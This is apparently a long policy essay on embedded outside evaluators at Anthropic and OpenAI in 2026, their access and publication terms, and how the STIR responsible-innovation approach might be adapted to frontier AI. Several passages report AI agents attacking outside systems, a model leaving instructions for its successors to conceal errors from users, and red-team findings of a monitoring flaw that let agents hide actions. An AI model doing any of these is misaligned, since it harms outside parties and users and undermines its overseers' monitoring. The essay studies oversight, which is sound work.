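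During 2026 several companies found that their AI agents had attacked outside computer systems without instructions to do so. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited these incidents on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). He used "pacing" to mean that companies continue to train models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposed three steps: embedded evaluators at every frontier company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

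Amodei wants the evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment, meaning whether models act as their developers intend. They would study the training process as well as the finished model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". His other two steps depend on these checks, since a company has little reason to slow down if it cannot tell whether its rivals are slowing down too.

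OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Anthropic's terms

Both companies had endorsed editorial freedom for evaluators in September. But as recently as 5 October they were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

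Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. One of Reuters's sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

METR made its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and to be open about what they withheld. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six researchers have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to talk to the researchers as they would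 to a colleague working on alignment.

The researchers are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture, the basic design of the network. Anthropic worries that architectural details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company says it generally tries to share these details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. An information barrier also prevents the METR team's colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects from seeing what the team is doing.

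METR may publish its judgement of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto publication. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that they defined beforehand. METR can then publicly describe the removals and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing their contents. For example, if METR found that a safety test failed because of some feature of a model's architecture, Anthropic could have the description of that feature removed from the report. METR could still report the failure and object that readers needed to know the cause.

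These terms apply only to the highest of three tiers.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval; evaluators can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier | METR |

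SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, the company's own assessment of the dangers its models pose. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. It defends requiring its approval for new evaluators' reports as a temporary measure while they learn how its models work and the two sides get used to each other. This is a reasonable way to avoid basic mistakes, but it also means that evaluators must earn from the company they are judging the right to publish freely.

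In September Anthropic had named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty's planned work includes model evaluations, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and checks on whether models act as intended. The details of its access and reporting were still unsettled at the time of the announcement, and in October Anthropic said that its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July.

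### OpenAI's narrower agreements

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that assessors would receive, according to the needs of each evaluation, some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and intermediate versions of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes how the four divide the work:

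- Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for results and so shapes its later behaviour.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs during post-training.
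- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish.

Apollo has disclosed the most about its terms. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Evaluators need to see the training process to test the first claim. OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during training for its successors to conceal errors from users, and a tester who saw only the released model would have no record of that.

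The agreement restricts Apollo to the claims, models and periods the two sides have settled on. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

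Another rule limits how Apollo can use what employees say. If an engineer told Apollo that a team had switched off a monitor during a training run, for example, Apollo could publish this only if it found independent evidence or OpenAI formally confirmed it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it weakened the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence for which outsiders most depend on insiders. METR's October proposal had asked for private interviews, and a list of employees chosen by the company is not equivalent.

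In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's September pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and Mowshowitz notes that it did not mention the September pledge. OpenAI says this is a first phase, with longer engagements to follow, and Apollo calls its pilot an ambitious first step towards broader rights. Mowshowitz is right about the terms, since access limited to four claims is less than an employee has. Whether OpenAI has retreated or only started small will depend on what it offers after the four months.

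Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed the White House agreement. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. A company could satisfy such an agreement without bringing evaluators in to work inside the company.

### The first results

A pilot at OpenAI preceded both agreements. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to attack the system the company uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and the researchers' computers stayed in the building.

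METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide a large number of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had since repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the repairs. Their findings also describe the system as it stood when they arrived, and OpenAI was expanding it during their visit.

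OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary on 22 October, more than two months after the work finished. Without OpenAI's approval, METR and Redwood could not disclose what it had removed. They said they expected more openness in future. The later terms at both companies are better because evaluators can now at least discuss redactions.

At Anthropic, one METR researcher had already done a similar three-week exercise, and in March METR reported several new weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring and security. METR then published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. The review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings came out on 20 October, and the review of the section on automated research and development on 5 November. METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for a year by then, and it is unclear whether the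 embedded team contributed to these two reviews, so they may not be a result of the new access.

The two red-teaming exercises are the best argument so far for giving outside evaluators access. Three researchers in total, with three weeks each, found faults in systems that two leading AI companies had built to supervise their own agents. Nobody could have found most of these faults by sending requests to a released model. But each exercise briefly tested one kind of safeguard, and a search for weaknesses does not measure how safe a company is overall.

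### Money and independence

Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise, access, freedom to publish, and independence, which it defines as owning no shares in the company and not relying on it financially or operationally. METR has a good claim to independence. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that it takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropic organisations and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

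Accenture's position is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's criteria. The two companies have each committed at least $1 billion to a joint effort to develop new safeguards. Faculty, as part of Accenture, could therefore assess protections that its parent company helped build, and a harsh verdict could damage a valuable partnership. Critics compare private evaluators to accountants whose audits suffered because they also wanted their clients' other business, and some conclude that only governments can do the evaluations.

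The best argument for Faculty is that a large consulting group can recruit and train many more people than a charity can, and that commercial auditors in other industries manage conflicts of interest with internal barriers and disclosure. Anthropic has so far made stronger promises about publication to METR, which has no money at stake, than to Faculty. If Anthropic gave Faculty the same freedom to publish, outsiders could at least compare the two organisations' findings.

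Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company needs its permission to enter. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this threatens independence whatever the terms of the contract. The social scientists in STIR also needed permission, but one who was turned away from a laboratory could try another, whereas METR needs good relations with a handful of companies to do its work.

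Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is authority, since a bank does not choose its examiners and cannot remove them when they become inconvenient.

The companies' concern about secrets also has some basis. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the second they probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An organisation whose staff know the internal workings of several frontier companies will still attract thieves. The information barrier around the embedded team limits what a single breach could expose, but it may also prevent researchers who notice a dangerous pattern at one company from warning colleagues at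 another until they publish.

### Whether six people are enough

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs supports the arrangement but says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports. In his experience of auditing large organisations, two auditors find real problems in the areas they have time to reach, and the client then treats the rest as safe. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as the models become more capable.

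John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the news the best he had seen all week and hoped other developers would copy it. He and Krell agree more than their tone suggests, because Krell also prefers six evaluators to none. The pilot at OpenAI supports both men's views, since two people quickly found serious faults but had time to examine only one system.

The number of evaluators matters less if they choose their targets well, as financial auditors do when they sample transactions. METR's broad access at Anthropic should let it follow a problem wherever it leads. Apollo has as many people at OpenAI and a much narrower task, so it is more likely to finish but could miss something important outside its four claims.

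### Proposals for legislation

In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI systems from taking over their own development entirely, and measures to pace the frontier as a whole. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei presents these as a minimum and opposes broad pre-emption, by which a national law would displace state rules.

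Amodei also has a theory of how voluntary steps spread without a law, which he calls a "race to the top". When Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, some recruits choose the company because of it and tell its competitors, who then become interested. OpenAI's response partly supports the theory, since it followed almost immediately with its own promise on evaluators. But OpenAI was slower to match the terms, and it had other reasons to act, including the White House agreement and the damage done by its own agents. Mowshowitz objects that the theory requires Anthropic to stay near the front, which encourages everyone to build more capable models sooner. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field.

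A legal requirement would apply to companies that had not volunteered. It could also settle who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and what a company may withhold, which companies now negotiate for themselves. If the law required only that evaluators be present, a company could comply by admitting a friendly consultant to a few meetings. Waldman's research on privacy law found that companies met vague duties with paperwork, which suggests that some would do the same here.

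### Embedded evaluators and STIR

Both arrangements place outsiders where researchers make technical decisions, and neither outsider works for the host. They differ in most other ways.

| | STIR | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Question | What is this researcher deciding, and what else might matter? | Are the company's models and safeguards as safe as it claims? |
| Expertise | Social science and philosophy | AI testing, computer security and biosecurity |
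| Access | Regular conversations with researchers for about 12 weeks | Internal systems, records and staff, for three weeks or much longer |
| Power to change the work | None; researchers decide | None reported; the company decides, under the pressure of publicity |
| Publication | Visitors publish as scholars, sometimes under a confidentiality agreement | The company can remove confidential material; METR and Apollo can discuss removals |

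The evaluators' question has the advantage of being testable. If a company claims that its monitors catch misbehaving agents, a skilled attacker can try to get past them, then try again after the company repairs any faults the first attempt found. Comparing the two attempts would provide the before-and-after evidence that STIR's visitors could not offer. METR and Redwood did the first half of such a test at OpenAI, and a return visit to check the repairs would complete it.

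Evaluators also have technical knowledge that many earlier assessors lacked. Doctors and insurers in the Dutch chip workshop had to accept the scientists' assurances about what was feasible, whereas METR can test a safeguard itself. But evaluators bring a narrower range of concerns, because people who have spent their careers on AI safety are likely to share many assumptions with the engineers they evaluate, often including that someone should build the next model.

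In Fisher's terms, the repairs at OpenAI are goal-directed change, because outsiders helped the company get working monitors, which it already wanted. Stavrianakis criticized STIR for improving the means while leaving the ends unchanged. This criticism fits the evaluators even better, since their agreements start from the company's own safety claims. STIR's visitors could at least ask a researcher whom the work might affect, and sometimes those conversations had unexpected results.

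### Effects that no evaluator has to examine

The evaluators' known assignments cover alignment, monitoring, safeguards, biological and chemical weapons, and the automation of AI research. None of them covers how a new model will affect employment or schools, who will gain power from it, or whether a different model would serve people better.

In his September essay, Amodei lists serious economic disruption among the main risks of AI and writes that a slower pace would give society time for "the necessary public deliberations" about how to use the technology. Yet he assigns the evaluators to safety practices and alignment, and leaves the rest to the company and to politics. Anthropic's staff already study how people use its models at work. Their research is useful, but the company is still assessing itself, a problem that embedded evaluators are meant to remedy in safety.

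The access terms would hinder a wider assessment even if somebody commissioned one. An evaluator who wanted to know whether a model was replacing junior programmers, or whether teenagers were relying on it for company, would start with records of how customers use it. METR cannot see customer data. There are good privacy reasons for this rule, and it makes little difference to a test of internal monitoring, but it keeps evaluators from seeing the best evidence about social effects.

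Alternative directions for research get even less attention. The automation of AI research is the clearest case, because Amodei considers it the main reason progress has become dangerously fast. METR reviews what Anthropic writes about the risks of automation, and if a speed limit is introduced, evaluators might check that companies obey it. In both roles, evaluators judge whether a company is following its chosen path safely. Genus and Stirling also criticized responsible innovation for neglecting alternative directions.

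There are reasons to keep the assignment narrow. The six evaluators already have more to read than they can manage, and they would do safety work less well if they also had to forecast unemployment. A company that expected them to question its purpose might not have let them in. Questions about jobs and power also require other skills, and elected governments have a better right than a non-profit to make the judgements involved. These are reasons to send different people to ask the wider questions, but by December 2026 neither company had announced an outside team to do so.

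## What it would take to assess a frontier model during its development

An assessor sent into an AI company to ask about jobs, power or alternative directions would be using methods that scholars developed in nanotechnology laboratories. Those methods relied on public money, scientists who were free to publish, years between the laboratory and the market, applications that people could name in advance, and researchers who could change their own experiments. Nanotechnology met these conditions only in part. Frontier AI lacks most of them, but an assessor could work around some of the gaps.

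### Which conditions carry over

A legislature cannot withhold grants from AI companies that finance their own research, but it may be able to offer other things they want. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) suggests that companies could share information about the AI systems they use internally in exchange for energy and better security. This would work like a funding condition, but only while a company needed the help.

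Publication is harder to replace. In November 2026 METR published a study of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, based on internal data and staff interviews. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Anthropic had also denied a small number of its requests for data, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

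Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so increase the risks that worry METR. This is a better reason for secrecy than commercial advantage alone, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement.

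Some measurements are easier to share. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better, and on a logarithmic scale the scores had fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposes that developers use the measure to compare their progress, although publishing it shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands. An assessor could follow such a score during training without learning how the company achieved it.

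The score doesn't predict what a model will be able to do. According to OpenAI's post, nobody could tell beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity. This makes it hard to meet the condition that people can name a technology's applications in advance. A team designing a blood test can ask nurses whether they would have time to use it, but a team pretraining a general-purpose model does not know whose work to ask about. Karnofsky (2025) argues in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits and might soon do almost anything a person can.

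A model's applications become easier to identify in post-training, when developers choose which of its abilities to bring out. An assessor interested in social effects could therefore ask broad questions about pretraining, such as how large the run should be and why, and save questions about particular users for post-training.

The remaining condition is that researchers can alter their own work. One nanotube researcher replaced his catalyst after talking to Fisher. An engineer at an AI company may likewise be able to change a dataset or a graded task, but managers decide the size of a training run and whether to release the model. Assessors would therefore have to speak to managers as well as engineers.

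### Brundage's proposals for responsible innovation in AI

Miles Brundage began applying responsible innovation to AI as a doctoral student at Arizona State University, and published *Artificial Intelligence and Responsible Innovation* in 2013. The following year he discussed the field with Nick Beckstead of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, who wanted to know how it related to possible global catastrophes from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology (Open Philanthropy, *A conversation with Miles Brundage*, 2014). Brundage later joined the institute. ASU News' *ASU student explores new frontiers of artificial intelligence* (2017) describes his use of collaboration and scenario planning.

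Guston chaired the committee, which included Fisher, that approved Brundage's dissertation in April 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT appeared. The dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage 2019), examined how far the practices of responsible innovation could apply to AI and assessed existing efforts to govern it. Brundage concentrated on AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses throughout the economy. He thought this made publication norms (shared expectations about what researchers disclose) and coordination among AI developers especially important.

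Disclosure and coordination have both since become practical problems. Anthropic's redactions raise the question of what a company should disclose when disclosure could help its rivals. Coordination matters because when one laboratory changes its plans after talking to an assessor, a competitor may still carry out the original plan. STIR had no way to prevent this, since its visitors worked with one laboratory at a time. Brundage identified the need for coordination, but responsible innovation cannot make competing companies coordinate.

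Brundage later led policy research at OpenAI. According to CNAS's *Dr. Miles Brundage*, he now directs a non-profit that aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. Universal auditing would address part of the coordination problem, because every developer would face the same scrutiny.

### Sixty days between releases

Andrew Maynard, a professor at Arizona State, has asked what happens when a technology's consequences arrive faster than people can develop solutions to them. ASU News' *Professor argues for risk-innovation framework in responsible AI advancement* (2024) reports his view that earlier technologies always moved faster than their effects on society, which gave people time to respond. That may not be true of AI.

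A STIR study ideally lasts 12 weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 and published *System Card: Claude Opus 5* the same month. Its successor came out 60 days later, on 22 September, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*. A 12-week study that began the day Opus 5 was released would have ended on 16 October, more than three weeks after Opus 5.5 replaced that model. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, according to R&D World.

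The comparison shows that a separate study of each model would be too slow. It does not show that Anthropic developed Opus 5.5 in 60 days, because the stages of development overlap and a later model may reuse much of an earlier one. Release dates also omit models that never reach the public. The Indian Express reports that METR learned of three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. It also learned of one from 2022.

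A standing assessor, who stays at the company after each model is finished, fits this pattern better. The assessor could follow a recurring decision, such as how much freedom to give AI agents, from one model to the next. Questions that came too late to affect one training run could inform the plan for another, and the earlier plans would provide a baseline for judging whether anything had changed.

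Experience inside the company matters too. METR's study ran for 78 days, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In that time, METR changed its mind more than once about what might hold back further progress, as it received more detailed information. A new team for each model would have to repeat much of this learning. Tests also go out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models master within months evaluations that researchers had meant to stay difficult for years.

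METR has come close to this role across several companies. Its *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single risk report, published between March and June, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. An assessor of social effects could work on a similar scale and compare how several companies make the same decision. Rotating some staff would help them keep their critical distance, though the team would lose some experience.

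A standing assessor would also need to report quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. The review came too late to inform decisions about those training runs, unless METR had raised the problem privately.

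The time available for assessment may be shrinking. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though Infobae notes that the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, pointed out in August 2026 that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration.

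### An illustration: training a model to work unattended

In this hypothetical example, an AI company has pretrained a new model and must decide whether to train it to carry out long tasks with nobody watching. The four headings come from the STIR decision protocol.

| Heading | What the team might write | Evidence the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The next post-training run could reward the model for finishing tasks that take several days | The plan for the run, dated before the first conversation |
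| Considerations | Customers want to delegate more work; monitors may miss harm that builds up slowly; people who now do these tasks could lose their jobs | Tests of the monitors on long tasks; records of how often staff intervene; interviews with customers' employees |
| Alternatives | Reward the model for stopping to consult a person; limit tasks to a few hours; wait for better monitors; leave the ability out | Small trials showing the cost and failure rate of each option |
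| Outcomes | The team trains the model to stop before any action it cannot undo, and records its reasons | The tasks and rewards the team actually used; tests of the finished model |

Several people could make parts of this decision. An engineer who writes training tasks could add points where the model should stop and ask. The head of post-training could change the mix of long and short tasks. Only senior executives could give up the product or delay it until the monitors improved. An assessor who spoke only to the engineer would probably hear, as Conley did in her genetics laboratory, that people there do not really make decisions.

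Public benchmarks would help only to a limited extent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the longest period METR could measure. Performance on tidy test tasks may also overstate what a model can do in an office. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter research tasks than influential forecasts imply. The assessor would therefore need the company's work records and testimony from people who supervise the agents.

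To show an effect, the assessor would compare the original plan with the training tasks the team used. Suppose the original plan rewarded only completed tasks, and the final tasks also rewarded the model for stopping before it deleted a customer's files. Dated notes could connect the change to a conversation. If the original plan already rewarded stopping, the assessor could not claim credit for it.

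Even a clear change might have another cause, such as an accident at a rival company. If several teams were planning similar runs, the company could randomly choose which of them met the assessor first, then compare their plans with those of the teams still waiting. The result would be most informative if a team accepted slower or less profitable work to protect someone outside the company.

### When AI does more of the research

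STIR depends on a person thinking about a decision before making it. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its AI research and development still works this way. The figures are based on a scale developed by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

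Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was at AL5. By subtraction, around two-thirds was at AL3, where a person still directed the work closely.

Anthropic produced these figures itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to rate AI-generated work carries a risk. However, METR's interviews suggest a similar picture. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assists them, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

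At AL3, an assessor can still sit beside a researcher and ask what else might work, but at AL4 the researcher may not know. If an AI agent had run the nanotube experiment, for example, the supervisor might have asked only for a higher yield and left the agent to compare the catalysts. The idea of a cleaner catalyst might then have appeared only in the agent's log, and an assessor who spoke only to the supervisor would have missed the decision that Fisher was able to influence.

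The assessor could read the agents' logs instead. The logs would record discarded options in more detail than the diaries that Guston and Sarewitz proposed, although an agent's written reasons may not fully explain its choice. The company could also instruct its agents to consider who might be affected before they choose. Agents would then fill in the protocol thousands of times a day, but nobody knows whether this would change their decisions. The exercise would also no longer have the lasting effect on scientists that Fisher hoped for.

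There is also far too much activity for a single visitor to follow. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 of those to human reviewers. The reviewers look for dangerous behaviour, so a routine decision with large effects on employment would be unlikely to reach them.

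An assessor would do better to focus on the choices people still make. Staff write the agents' instructions, decide which results to accept, and divide computing power between projects. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety work in one week in July. Anthropic cautions that computing power is an imperfect measure of a company's attention to safety, but an assessor could still ask who chose that share and what else they considered.

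The people who make these choices may have little time to discuss them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at the company as Claude writes more of the code. A reviewer with a growing queue will be reluctant to spend an hour each week with a social scientist. Managers would need a reason to set that time aside.

### Grants, contracts, purchases and laws

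Governments and customers could provide such a reason in several ways.

| Source of leverage | What it could require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Funding conditions | An assessment before researchers receive money, computing power or other help | A company that does not need the help can decline it |
| A contract with an assessor | Access to staff and records, and the right to publish | The company helps to write the terms and can decide not to renew |
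| Public procurement | A record of development decisions before a government buys the product | It affects only companies that want the sale, and often comes late |
| Law | The same duties for every developer it covers | Legislators act slowly, and companies can satisfy vague duties with paperwork |

A large public computing centre could withhold access to its computers, as Stanford withholds grants, but this would not affect a company with its own data centres. Assessors can already get access to the most advanced models through contracts, as METR has at Anthropic.

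Unlike grants, procurement lets a government influence companies that take no research funding. A health service could announce two years ahead that it would buy AI systems only from developers who had recorded which groups of patients they consulted, what those patients said and what the developers changed. Developers would then have a reason to begin the record before training. If the service asked for the record only at the time of purchase, a developer could write a persuasive history after the system was built.

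Only a law could cover a developer that wanted neither government help nor government customers. The Institute for Progress recommends that the US Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. It also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, at least $84 million a year so that officials can understand the information they receive. These measures would give assessors better evidence but would not give anyone the power to stop a project.

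### Voluntary adjustment or binding approval

Leaving the final decision to researchers, as STIR did, works well when a change helps both the public and the laboratory. It works less well when safety would cost a company money or let a competitor overtake it. The delay in METR's review points to another weakness. An outsider may conclude that a company has passed its own warning level and still have no way to stop the next training run.

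Amodei now favours binding rules for some of these cases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared frontier models to aircraft and medicines, and proposed that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. A government could block the release of a model whose risks it found unacceptable.

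Amodei cites Collingridge's dilemma to explain why he did not ask for this earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so strict rules might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He supported disclosure laws instead, and believes the evidence is now strong enough to go further. His argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, which AI agents have already carried out, but it does not apply to effects that remain unclear, such as how reliance on AI might change what children learn.

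Approval before release would also come too late for some of the risks on his list, which can arise while a company is using a model internally. Stix and colleagues found that regulators of dangerous biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides already oversee work at the research stage, through risk evaluations and limits on access. They also examined more than 20 passed or proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could cover use within the company in most of them. A government could therefore require approval before employees used a dangerous new model, although a court might read "deploy" more narrowly.

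Opponents of binding approval rightly point out that regulators usually know less than the companies they supervise, and that a delay could postpone useful medicines as well as dangerous models. The Institute for Progress also warns against creating a regulator that officials are likely to misuse. It prefers to define severe risks and set thresholds in advance. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power from the risky research into safety work or useful applications. Setting thresholds in advance gives companies time to prepare, but someone must still measure whether they have crossed one.

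Political support is also uncertain. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that after Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued that companies could pace themselves. A government with the power to block a model might never use that power, or might use it to favour one company over another. Amodei's proposal includes safeguards against favouritism, but courts or independent officials would have to enforce them.

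Binding approval could also make research conversations less honest. Researchers could speak freely to STIR's visitors, but an engineer who knew an admission could block a model might consult a lawyer before answering. The person who discusses a decision with engineers should therefore not be the one who approves it.

In the hypothetical case of the unattended model, an inspector could forbid the company to let it work alone until the monitors had passed an independent test. Whether they had passed is a narrow question, and both sides could examine the evidence. A social scientist could separately ask the team which jobs it had in mind, whether the people doing them wanted the help, and why the model should work alone at all. The team could still reject the answers, but a contract or law could require it to publish its reasons.
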